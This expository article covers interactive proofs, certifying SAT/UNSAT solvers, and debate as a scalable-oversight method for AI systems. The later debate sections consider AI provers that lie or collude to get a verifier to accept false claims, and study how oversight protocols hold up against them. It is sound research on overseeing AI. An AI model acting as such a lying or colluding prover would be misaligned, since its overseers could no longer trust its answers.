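Aaronson's *The Fable of the Chessmaster* retells a story by Steven Rudich about a man who claims to be God and offers as proof that nobody can beat him at chess when he plays White. Onlookers object that they could never try every sequence of moves, but a short series of random questions about polynomials would expose a false claim. The theorem covers chess-like games on boards of any size if the number of moves is at most polynomial in the board's size, a condition that Yuen's *A visit from Alice and Bob* places on both chess and Go. Without this limit, a game might last too long to write down as a formula of polynomial length.

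V becomes convinced that E can win, but learns little about how. If E moves first, the prover's first message is a polynomial P for which P(0) and P(1) show whether E can still win after each opening move. V then sets the variables to numbers like 8 and 3, which don't correspond to any position in the game. To play as E, V would need a new conversation before each move. Shamir notes in the conference paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), that known techniques make such proofs zero-knowledge, so V learns only that the claim is true. This assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

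The conviction is also statistical, so V can reduce the chance of error but never eliminate it. Babai describes interactive proofs as proofs by "overwhelming statistical evidence", in contrast to the formal proofs of NP.

More importantly, V can't convince anyone else by showing them a transcript of an accepting conversation, because anyone with enough computing power can forge one for a false claim. A satisfying assignment, by contrast, convinces everyone who checks it, whoever wrote it down. If we reverse the order of the quantifiers in the example, E must choose x before A chooses y. A now wins by copying x, so the claim is false and the correct first message is the polynomial 0. A forger writes X instead, which passes the check for "there exists" because it equals 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. The forger then records 0 as V's random number. The polynomials X and 0 agree at 0, so the remaining claim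 is true, and the forger can fill in the other rounds honestly. Every check in this transcript succeeds. In a live conversation modulo 101, V would have picked 0 with probability 1/101.

The conversation is therefore evidence only because the prover committed to each polynomial before V chose the next number. V knows this because it tossed the coins. Onlookers can be convinced too if they watch the conversation and trust the coins, which don't have to be secret. Someone who only reads the transcript later has to trust that V tossed the coins honestly and wasn't working with the prover, or else question the prover again.

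In 1986 Amos Fiat and Shamir proposed turning public-coin protocols into written proofs by using a cryptographic hash function to compute V's random numbers from the prover's earlier messages. Anyone can check such a proof, but a prover with unlimited computing power could search for messages that produce numbers that let a false claim pass. If every PSPACE problem had written proofs of polynomial length that were secure even against such a prover, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, even if readers used their own random coins to check them. Such proofs for UNSAT would also make it collapse.

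## What the honest prover must be able to compute

Soundness of an interactive proof means that V rejects a false claim with high probability, even if the prover is hostile and has unlimited computing power. Completeness requires only that some prover can get true claims accepted, and the definition of IP doesn't limit how much computation that prover needs. V will reject true claims from a prover that knows the right answer but can't carry out the honest strategy. Goldreich points out that limiting the honest prover's computation strengthens the completeness guarantee, while limiting that of cheating provers weakens the soundness guarantee.

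The honest prover can't be much weaker than an algorithm that decides the problem, because anyone could decide it by running the prover and V together on one machine. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that a polynomial-time honest prover for UNSAT would therefore let randomised polynomial-time algorithms decide every problem in NP. The remaining question is how much more the honest prover must do than decide the problem.

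### Counting to prove a contradiction

In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover that computes its sums directly takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. Czerner and colleagues estimate that a prover checking ten million assignments per second could handle at most 33 variables in twenty minutes.

Deciding the formula may be far easier. Take any formula H that doesn't mention x, and consider

x ∧ ¬x ∧ H.

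The first two parts contradict each other, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever H is. Its polynomial is x(1 − x) times the polynomial of H. If H has N satisfying assignments, the honest prover's first message is therefore

q₁(X) = N · (X − X²).

To send this message, the prover has to know N, even though the claim doesn't depend on N. If it guesses a wrong value N′, the message is still 0 at both 0 and 1, so it passes V's first check. But unless V happens to pick 0 or 1 as its challenge, the prover must then defend a false claim, even though its original claim was true. V and the prover could agree beforehand to simplify formulas as obvious as this one, but solvers find contradictions in many less obvious ways, and each would need its own shortcut.

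A prover that can solve #SAT is strong enough, because every coefficient it sends is a sum of the kind #P covers. By Toda's theorem, the ability to solve #SAT is also enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, whereas UNSAT is on the hierarchy's first level.

Goldreich lists three senses in which an honest prover can count as "relatively efficient". In cryptography, it usually means that the prover runs in polynomial time once it has some extra information, such as a certificate. A second sense compares the prover's running time with that of the best deterministic algorithm for the problem. The brute-force prover for 3-SAT used to be defensible by this standard, because under the Exponential Time Hypothesis every algorithm needs 2^{cn} steps, and 2ⁿ is only a fixed power of that. The algorithms of October 2026 removed that defence for formulas of any fixed clause width. The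 third sense is the most useful for comparing problems with their proofs.

### Provers no stronger than the problem

Suppose that the honest prover runs in polynomial time but may query an oracle for the very problem it is proving things about. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser, in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994), call an interactive proof with such a prover competitive. Several of the protocols met so far qualify:

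- For graph non-isomorphism, the prover only has to say which of two graphs V's graph H came from. An oracle that decides isomorphism answers that in one query.
- For SAT, the prover can use the oracle to find a satisfying assignment, one variable at a time.
- For exact counts, a #SAT oracle supplies the sums in the sum-check protocol.
- For TQBF, the honest prover's polynomials need only polynomial memory to compute, so an oracle for TQBF can supply them bit by bit.

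UNSAT is missing from this list. It lies between problems with competitive proofs in complexity, but no known protocol for it works with a prover that can only decide satisfiability.

Bellare and Goldwasser showed that some problems in NP probably have no competitive proof. Their argument uses problems in which very few inputs matter, such as those whose only possible yes-inputs are rows of 1s with a power-of-two length. A polynomial-time prover working on an input of length n can query the oracle only on inputs of length up to nᶜ, for some constant c, and only about c·log₂ n of those can be yes-inputs. The oracle's answers on them form a table of about c·log₂ n bits, so there are only about nᶜ possible tables.

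If the problem had a competitive proof, a randomised algorithm could solve it in polynomial time without the oracle. The algorithm would try every table, run the honest prover against V with that table in place of the oracle, and answer yes if some table regularly makes V accept. The correct table works for a yes-input, and soundness guarantees that no table works for a no-input. But problems of this kind can encode any problem that a nondeterministic machine can solve in double-exponential time, by writing the k-th possible input as a row of 2ᵏ ones. Randomised algorithms could then solve all of those problems in double-exponential time too, which most complexity theorists doubt.

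Such a problem is in NP, so its yes-inputs have short certificates, but a prover that can only decide the problem cannot find them. No similar argument applies to UNSAT, which has exponentially many inputs of each length that matter.

### Checking a program with its own answers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan arrived at the same subject from software testing. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), they ask how a user can trust a program's answer on one particular input without proving the program correct. A checker for a decision problem is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm C that receives an input w and may run an untrusted program P on any inputs it likes. It must satisfy two conditions:

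- If P is correct on every input, C approves P's answer on w with high probability.
- If P's answer on w is wrong, C reports a fault with high probability, whatever P does on other inputs.

If P is right about w but wrong elsewhere, C may do either.

Graph isomorphism has a checker, C. If the program P outputs "isomorphic" for two graphs, C uses further outputs from P to find the renumbering one vertex at a time, then tests it. If P outputs "not isomorphic", C runs the protocol with hidden coins and uses P as the prover, querying it on whether each renumbered graph is isomorphic to the first.

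Competitive proofs for both the yes-answers and the no-answers of a problem give a checker for it. C runs the matching verifier and calls P wherever the honest prover would have queried the oracle, so a faulty P is just another cheating prover. The converse fails because a program is a fixed function, whose answer to one question can't depend on what C asked before, while a prover remembers the whole conversation and can adapt. Blum and Kannan's exact statement is that a problem has a checker if and only if its yes-answers and its no-answers both have interactive proofs in which the honest prover just answers instances of the problem and soundness only has to hold against provers that are fixed functions.

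Soundness against fixed functions is weaker than ordinary soundness. Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser proved that proofs of this kind exist for the same problems as proofs with several provers that can't communicate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* relies on this result.

Some problems provably have no checker. Suppose a problem has a checker C, and let P₀ and P₁ be programs that are correct everywhere except perhaps on w, where P₀ answers no and P₁ answers yes. One of them is entirely correct, so C accepts it, and the other is wrong on w, so C reports a fault. One can therefore find the answer for w from the answers to other inputs alone. In *Languages That Are Easier Than Their Proofs* (1991), Richard Beigel, Bellare, Joan Feigenbaum and Goldwasser constructed a problem for which this is impossible. Their construction needs no unproved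 assumption, but the problem requires about n^{log n} memory, more than PSPACE allows. For similar problems inside NP, they needed an assumption about triple-exponential time.

### Can a SAT solver prove UNSAT?

When P answers "satisfiable", C can easily check the answer by using P to find an assignment and testing it. Only "unsatisfiable" answers remain, so SAT has a checker exactly when UNSAT has an interactive proof that is sound against provers that are fixed functions and in which the honest prover only answers SAT questions. An ordinary interactive proof for UNSAT with the same limit on the honest prover would give a checker for SAT, but it is not known whether a checker would give such a proof.

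A prover that can solve SAT can convince V that a set is large if the set's members have short certificates, because the prover's search in the hashing test used for public coins is then an NP problem. Using random coins, it can also estimate the number of satisfying assignments to within a small percentage, by a method that Larry Stockmeyer published in 1983. Neither ability helps much with UNSAT. The hashing test gives evidence that a set is large, but a proof of UNSAT must show that the set of satisfying assignments is empty. The sum-check protocol needs exact values modulo p, so even an estimate that is off by one is useless.

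In 2010 Mohammad Mahmoody and David Xiao found a condition under which SAT would have a checker. They considered search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions are easy to test, such as factoring. If a randomised algorithm could decide SAT given solutions to such problems, C could run it, use P to find each solution, and test that solution before relying on it. P has to be a fixed function, because a prover that had seen some of C's coins could choose, among several valid solutions, the ones that make the algorithm err. If the algorithm were deterministic, the list of solutions would be a certificate, and NP would equal coNP. No algorithm of either kind is known.

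The question of whether SAT has a checker stayed open for more than three decades after Blum and Kannan's paper. The November 2026 multi-prover paper on resolution refutations, which is about letting the prover prove UNSAT with little computation, cites no answer. This is only weak evidence that no answer has appeared, because many old questions were resolved that year.

### Solvers that prove their own answers

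Software engineers already have a solver that takes time T on a given formula, and they would be satisfied with an honest prover that takes not much longer than T. Czerner and colleagues call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if the honest prover's running time exceeds the algorithm's by at most a factor polynomial in the input size. The standard sum-check prover is not competitive with any reasonable solver, because it needs exponential time even on easy formulas.

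Couillard and colleagues built blic, the program for TQBF and counting mentioned earlier, around binary decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flow chart in which each node tests one variable, and nodes with identical continuations merge into one. The formula that is true when an odd number of k variables are true has a diagram of about 2k nodes, against 2ᵏ rows in a table. If a node tests x and leads to u when x is false and to v when x is true, its polynomial is

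(1 − x) · u + x · v.

The diagram for x ∨ y tests x, stops with "true" if x is true, and otherwise tests y. Its polynomial is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. The prover can evaluate a diagram's polynomial at any field values in one pass through the diagram, so the prover's work depends on the diagram's size rather than on 2ⁿ.

That covers polynomials of degree 1 in each variable. The protocol also needs the polynomials of degree 2 that exist just before each reduction. Couillard and colleagues found that the solver computes those anyway. The usual method for joining two diagrams with "and" or "or" can proceed one variable at a time, and its intermediate diagrams represent exactly the polynomials the prover has to send.

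Blic solved 96 of 172 false formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with ten minutes for each, while three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. The bound on V's error never exceeded 10⁻⁸·⁹, a little worse than the 10⁻¹⁰ in the paper's abstract. Solvers based on diagrams do badly on formulas with very many variables, and the test set left out the competition track that features such formulas.

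No modern SAT solver uses decision diagrams, so Czerner and colleagues turned to resolution, using the Davis–Putnam procedure of 1960. The procedure removes one variable x at a time. It resolves every clause that contains x with every clause that contains ¬x, then discards all clauses that mention x. If an empty clause is left at the end, the original formula is unsatisfiable. The protocol works backwards from the last formula to the original, which V can evaluate itself. At each step V needs a rule that turns the polynomial of one formula into that of the next while treating only x as a variable, since all other variables already have random values.

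Their solution is an unusual arithmetisation, in which 0 stands for true, "and" becomes a sum and "or" a product. The literal x becomes 1 − x, as one would expect, but ¬x becomes x³. Let A be the sum of what remains of the clauses containing x after deleting x, let B be the same for ¬x, and let C come from all other clauses. The formula's polynomial is then

(1 − x)A + x³B + C.

The coefficient of x is −A, the coefficient of x³ is B, and the constant term is A + C. V can therefore recover A, B and C and compute AB + C, the polynomial of the formula after resolution. If ¬x had become x instead of x³, the coefficient of x would be B − A, and V couldn't separate A from B. For the clauses x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y from the earlier formula G, A and B are both 1 − y and C is 0, so the result is (1 − y)², which represents y ∨ y. A clean-up step removes the duplicate and leaves 1 − y, which represents the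 clause y.

The program, icdp, solved 79 of 108 difficult formulas within twenty minutes each, including some with more than 50 variables, which is well beyond brute force. But the modern solver Kissat was about 100,000 times faster on the same formulas, mostly because Davis–Putnam is an old method. Very few users would accept that delay to save V a fraction of a second.

The multi-prover paper's protocol, ResCertify, accepts any resolution refutation, including those produced by faster solvers. Its honest prover encodes the whole refutation in three polynomials: one gives the clause at each position, and the other two give the positions of the clauses it came from. V checks at random values that every new clause follows from two earlier ones and that the list reaches the empty clause. At the end V needs one value of each polynomial. V can do the last check of the Davis–Putnam protocol alone,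 by evaluating the input formula. But a refutation may be exponentially long, so in ResCertify V gets the values from a second prover, which can't communicate with the first and whose answers are fixed in advance.

V can't verify that the two provers are separate, so the paper recommends such protocols for catching faults but advises against using them to defend against attackers. The existing program relies on a stronger assumption, which it doesn't check, that the prover answers from polynomials of the right form. Under that assumption, it handled all but 16 of 2,890 formulas, with up to 250 variables, within an hour each. It can't yet handle DRAT, the format in common use.

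*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) extends the decision-diagram method to model checking, which decides whether a design such as a circuit meets its specification. The prover first sends a list of the operations the solver performed on its diagrams, and V then checks the whole list without repeating any of the operations. The list is usually much shorter than the computation, though in the worst case it is exponentially long. The protocol can save memory by following the solver's order, which lets the solver discard diagrams as it goes, but this again assumes a prover whose answers don't depend on earlier questions.

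| program | method it certifies | honest prover's time | V's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| blic | decision diagrams for TQBF | about 2.8 times the solving time | about 1 second on the largest domino game, where the checker for a rival solver took about 90 minutes |
| icdp | Davis–Putnam | a nearly constant multiple of the solving time | at most 0.2 milliseconds |
| ResCertify | any resolution refutation | about 150 times the solving time of PicoSAT | about a thousandth of the time for checking the larger refutations directly |
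| iSMC | decision diagrams for model checking | 1 to 2.8 times the solving time | at most 3.6 seconds |

The figures somewhat overstate blic's performance because the rival solver and its checker are written in Python, a slow language. iSMC's solver was also 5.84 times slower on average than NuSMV, an established model checker, before counting the time spent on the proof. Still, the honest prover's overhead has fallen from exponential on every input to a constant factor for decision diagrams. For resolution, the choice is currently between an obsolete solver and a protocol that needs a second prover or some trust in the first.

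### When the computation is tractable

Another line of work sets hard problems aside and requires the honest prover to run in polynomial time. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced such protocols in 2008, and complexity theorists call them doubly efficient. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe them as having a polynomial-time prover and an even more efficient verifier. The 2008 protocol represents the computation as a layered circuit. V starts with a claim about the output, uses the sum-check protocol to reduce it to a claim about the layer below, and continues down to the input, which it can read. For a circuit with S gates and a regular enough structure, V's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the prover's time, in this protocol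 and a later refinement by Justin Thaler, as S times a constant or a factor of order log S. Doubly efficient protocols are useful to a client that rents a large computer, but they cover only computations that the prover can finish in polynomial time. For UNSAT, one could apply the protocol to the circuit that tries all 2ⁿ assignments, but the honest prover would again need at least 2ⁿ steps.

### Networks that learn the honest role

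In all these protocols, a person writes the honest prover's program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum instead train a neural network as the honest prover. A self-proving model outputs an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier V. Soundness is unchanged because it holds against every prover. Completeness now requires only that the model give a correct answer and prove it on most inputs drawn from some distribution.

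They propose two ways of training such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates interactions that V accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it interacts with V and receives a reward when V accepts.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors. To prove that g is the greatest common divisor of a and b, the model also outputs integers u and v with ua + vb = g. V checks this equation and checks that g divides both a and b. Every common divisor of a and b also divides ua + vb, which equals g, so none can exceed g. For 91 and 35, the greatest common divisor is 7, and the model can output u = 2 and v = −5, since 2 · 91 − 5 · 35 = 7.

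A small transformer learned to give the right divisor almost every time for numbers up to 10,000, but it was less reliable at proving its answers. After transcript learning, V accepted about 60% of the model's proofs, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 78%. The best result, about 96%, came from transcripts that also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the classical way to find u and v. The model thus often gave the right answer without being able to prove it, even though Euclid's algorithm produces the proof quickly.

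The proof in this experiment is also an ordinary certificate, which V can check without coins or a conversation, so the result gives little evidence about longer protocols. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes self-proving models as a way to produce proofs for computations that already have interactive proofs, in contrast to its own work on new interactive proofs. Other researchers train the verifier too, although no theorem guarantees the soundness of a trained verifier. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller trained model could check.

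Training doesn't reduce what the honest prover must compute either. A network playing the sum-check prover for x ∧ ¬x ∧ H would have to output the exact number of satisfying assignments of H, no matter how quickly it detected the contradiction.

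## Two provers who disagree: debate

The interactive proof for TQBF needs random numbers and polynomials because V faces a single prover. If a second prover defends the opposite answer, V can let the two play the game instead. One prover argues that the quantified formula is true and plays E, and the other argues that it is false and plays A. Each sees all of the other's moves. Once every variable has a value, V evaluates the formula and rules "yes" if it is true and "no" if it is false.

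### The side with the true answer can always win

E has a winning strategy exactly when the quantified formula is true, and A has one when it is false. We can see why by working backwards from the end of the game. Once every variable has a value, V's evaluation decides the winner. One move earlier, the player to move can win if either value leads to a win for that player, and otherwise the opponent wins. Repeating this step back to the start labels every position as won for E or for A. A player who starts in a position won for them can always stay in such positions, whatever the opponent does.

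If the prover with the true answer plays this way, V never errs and needs no coins or algebra. A verifier without coins can decide only problems in NP with one prover, but with two it can decide every problem in PSPACE by first translating the problem into a TQBF game. No problem outside PSPACE can be decided by a debate of polynomial length, because the low-memory search that solves TQBF works for any such debate.

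The guarantee depends on how well the truthful side plays. With F = (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z) as before, E can win ∃x ∀y ∃z F by setting x to true and z to the opposite of y. A can win ∃x ∃z ∀y F by setting y equal to z. Here are two games for each claim.

| claim | correct answer | moves | F | V's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∃x ∀y ∃z F | yes | x true, y true, z false | true | yes |
| ∃x ∀y ∃z F | yes | x true, y true, z true | false | no |
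| ∃x ∃z ∀y F | no | x true, z false, y false | false | no |
| ∃x ∃z ∀y F | no | x true, z false, y true | true | yes |

V evaluates F correctly in all four games, but two of its rulings are wrong. In the second row, E sets z to true and loses a game it could have won, so V rejects a true claim. In the last row, A makes a similar mistake by setting y to true, and V accepts a false claim. In an interactive proof, an honest prover's mistake can cause only the first of these errors, the rejection of a true claim.

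### Alternation

The equivalence between polynomial-length games and polynomial memory predates interactive proofs. *Alternation* (1981, following two conference papers in 1976), by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, studies machines that can branch in two ways. The machine accepts at an existential branch if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch if all of them do. Using the midpoint method that also turns PSPACE problems into TQBF games, the paper proves that such a machine can do in about s² steps whatever an ordinary machine can do with s cells of memory. Conversely, an ordinary machine needs only about t cells to simulate t steps of an alternating one. Alternating polynomial time is therefore the same as PSPACE.

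Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes these machines as two players who argue before a polynomial-time referee, and surveys what happens when coin tosses replace one player. Christos Papadimitriou had shown that the class is still PSPACE if E plays against random moves and the question is whether E can win at least half the time. The public-coin interactive proof is a game of the same type, but E's chance of winning must be either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, and meeting that requirement took the algebra of 1989.

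Some hard problems become easy to debate when an opponent can choose its moves. For UNSAT, one prover claims that a formula has no solution, and the other must reply with a satisfying assignment, which V tests. If the reply fails the test, V concludes that the formula is unsatisfiable. This debate takes one message, whereas the sum-check protocol takes a round for every variable. But the failed reply is evidence only if the second prover would have found a solution if one existed.

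### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such games to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly, a problem known as scalable oversight. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

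"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a large tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows a single path through it, with each debater choosing the branch that most weakens the other's case. Similarly, a novice who could never find the best move in Go can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

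Irving and colleagues compare ways of supervising an AI system to complexity classes. Supervision resembles P if people can produce the answers themselves, and NP if they can only recognise good ones. A debate with a fixed number of turns corresponds to a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and one with polynomially many turns to PSPACE. They stress that these are analogies, and that they don't expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

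They also show how to debate a count, using the number of primes in a range. Suppose that Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is wrong:

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 15.
2. She claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15.
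3. She claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob picks 14 to 15.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob picks 15.

V checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the total under dispute and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. For the range below 2ⁿ, this takes n rounds. The same halving fails with one prover because V has to pick halves at random, whereas Bob can work out the true counts and so picks the correct half every time.

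The one experiment in the proposal used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could identify 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player named the correct digit, a liar committed to a wrong one, and they then took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Both players chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment tests near-optimal play, not whether AI systems can learn to play that well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports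 that later experiments with people and language models mostly found that debate makes judges more accurate, except in set-ups with fewer rounds or where the debaters had less of an information advantage over the judge.

### Checking one gate

V still has to evaluate the whole formula at the end of a TQBF game, but the provers can do most of that work too. In cross-examination, one prover writes out an entire computation, the other picks a single step it claims is wrong, and V checks only that step.

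Suppose E has won the first game in the table, with x and y true and z false, but A insists that F came out false. A circuit with five gates computes F, and A writes down a value for every gate, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| gate | rule | correct value | A's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | x ∨ y | 1 | 1 |
| g₂ | y ∨ z | 1 | 1 |
| g₃ | ¬y ∨ ¬z | 1 | 0 |
| g₄ | g₁ ∧ g₂ | 1 | 1 |
| g₅ | g₃ ∧ g₄ | 1 | 0 |

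E points to g₃. V reads that y is 1, z is 0 and A's value for the gate is 0. The value should be 1, so V rules for E. If E had pointed to g₅ instead, it would have lost, because A's value of 0 for g₅ does follow from A's values for g₃ and g₄.

Whenever A's output is wrong, E can point to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If the gates are listed so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, the first gate with a wrong value is such a gate, because its inputs are correct. If A has filled in every gate correctly, E has nothing to point to, and V rules for A.

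### How little the verifier has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures debates by the number of bits V has to read. Let f be a function that maps n input bits to one output bit. Both provers know the input; one argues that the output is 0 and the other that it is 1. V may read any bits of the input and of the provers' messages, choosing each after seeing the earlier ones. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which there is a debate where V never reads more than ℓ bits and the prover with the correct answer can always win. There is no limit on how much the provers write or compute.

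If a circuit with s gates computes f, cross-examination gives

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

V reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate is in dispute, then the claimed values of that gate and its two inputs. For the five-gate circuit, that is six bits with the logarithm rounded up, more than the three V would need to read x, y and z. The benefit appears with larger formulas. A circuit for a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three variables has 1,289 gates, two for each clause and 429 to join the clauses. After a TQBF game on this formula, V needs to read 14 bits of the debate, provided it can look up the disputed gate in the formula. In the interactive proof for a game of that size, the prover sent about 130 kilobytes.

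Another bound, useful for shallow circuits, comes from having the provers trace a path from the output gate to a single input bit. At an "and" gate that should output 0, the prover arguing for 0 names an input to the gate that is 0. At an "or" gate that should output 1, the other prover names one that is 1. V reads the path and the input bit at its end, which is one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a circuit with n² gates and depth n, that is n + 1 bits, while cross-examination needs only about 2 log₂ n.

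If f depends on all n input bits, the verifier V must read at least about log₂ n bits in any debate. A verifier that reads ℓ bits one after another can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates. Every input bit must be among these positions, since otherwise changing that bit could change the correct answer without V being able to detect it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that the functions with DQC of order log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the input's length. The advice is needed because DQC allows a different verifier for each input length.

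One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the verifier. Every problem in the class has a debate of polynomial length whose verifier is a circuit of polynomial size. After that debate, one prover writes out the value of every gate in the circuit, and the other points to one gate. The new verifier then reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, where m is the size of the circuit. Since m is polynomial in n, this is of order log n.

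In the other direction, a verifier V that reads at most a·log₂ n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ places. The provers can skip every round that V would never look at, because each can imagine a reply from its opponent and continue. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and a polynomial-size lookup table, supplied as advice, can replace V.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a million-bit input, V needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. That figure is the lower bound, log₂ 10⁶. Their upper bound depends on the size of the original verifier's circuit, and is 43 bits for n² gates and 63 for n³. Both are still tiny, but the provers have to write out all n² or n³ values.

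Letting the verifier toss coins hardly reduces the number of bits it must read. Even if it may err in up to a third of cases, it has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits when f depends on its whole input. In the 1990s, Feigenbaum, Anne Condon, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor showed that a coin-tossing referee can decide any PSPACE debate by reading a constant number of bits of the transcript, if the players encode their moves suitably. That theorem, which Feigenbaum surveys, is compatible with the lower bound because it doesn't count the input bits the referee reads, whereas DQC does.

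The bound for circuits also implies that any circuit for f must have at least 2^{DQC(f) − 3} gates. A problem in NP with a DQC of at least log₂ n + 6 would therefore need at least 8n gates, while the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n. They hope that a fairly simple argument about one function could produce a breakthrough, but concede that DQC bounds may be as hard to prove as circuit bounds. Their main theorem also limits this approach. Every problem in NP lies in PSPACE, so its DQC is at most c·log₂ n for some constant c, and the inequality can never show that it needs more than about nᶜ gates. The approach therefore can't prove that SAT needs circuits of more than polynomial size, which would be one way to show that P ≠ NP.

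### Hidden messages

In all these debates the provers see each other's messages. Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced refereed games, in which V tosses coins and exchanges private messages with each prover. A prover that doesn't know what V has asked the other can't adapt its answers to those questions. Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that one-round refereed games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that those with polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time (Kol and Raz, 2014, *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*). According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, little seems to be known about the power of games between these two extremes.

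Such games can be solved in exponential time (EXP), but polynomial memory is no longer known to be enough. When moves are hidden, the best strategy may be random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a position can't always be labeled a win for one side. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed how to compute the best random strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which is exponential in the length of the input.

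Refereed games are the first protocols here known to decide problems outside P, because EXP is known to be larger than P, while nobody has proved that PSPACE is. This doesn't quite prove that V needs the provers, because V tosses coins and it is still open whether randomised polynomial-time algorithms could solve every problem in EXP.

If one player also forgets its own earlier moves, the games can decide even more problems. Feigenbaum reports that when only the player arguing for "yes" forgets, the games decide exactly the problems in NEXP, which have certificates of exponential length that can take exponential time to check. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reached NEXP with a debate rule that they also called cross-examination, although it differs from pointing at a gate. A debater may question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened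 since, so a liar who has changed its story risks contradicting itself.

Kol and Raz suggest a practical use for hidden messages. A client with a large computation could hire two competing cloud providers and find the correct answer as long as one is reliable. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, the client exchanges d^{1/r} bits with them, up to a factor polynomial in log s, in r rounds. The 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum needs only one provider, but its communication and number of rounds both grow in proportion to d.

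### What debate assumes

An interactive proof is sound even if its only prover is a liar. Debate, by contrast, needs four conditions to reach the right answer:

- One prover argues for the true answer.
- That prover can find its winning moves.
- Each prover wants only to win.
- V judges the last step correctly.

The two kinds of protocol fail in different ways when something goes wrong.

| what goes wrong | interactive proof with one prover | debate without coins |
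|---|---|---|
| the side with the true answer plays badly | V may reject a true claim | V may reject a true claim or accept a false one |
| every prover wants V to accept a false claim | V still rejects it with high probability | V accepts it |
| a prover can predict V's coins | V may accept a false claim | no effect |
| V makes a mistake in its last check | V may rule wrongly | V may rule wrongly |

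Guan and colleagues object that debate needs a truthful prover, which is a strong assumption because oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any AI system. Irving and colleagues could reply that the game is supposed to produce honesty. For a yes-or-no question, V can assign one prover to each answer, so that one of them argues for the truth whatever it believes. In the formula game, that prover's honest strategy also wins against every possible opponent. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this property makes training much more stable than if the right reply depended on the opponent's strategy. The reply to Guan and colleagues seems right on this point, but it makes debate depend more on the other conditions, since a prover assigned to the truth may be unable or unwilling to win.

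A winning strategy helps a prover only if the prover can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that the prover proposing an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct, and argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore focus on learning. In TQBF, finding the winning moves is in general as hard as deciding any PSPACE problem. Chen and colleagues add that the two provers need equal computing ability. Irving and colleagues would arrange this by using the same neural network for both sides. Even then, refuting a lie may take far more computation than inventing it, and sometimes neither prover can find the flaw.

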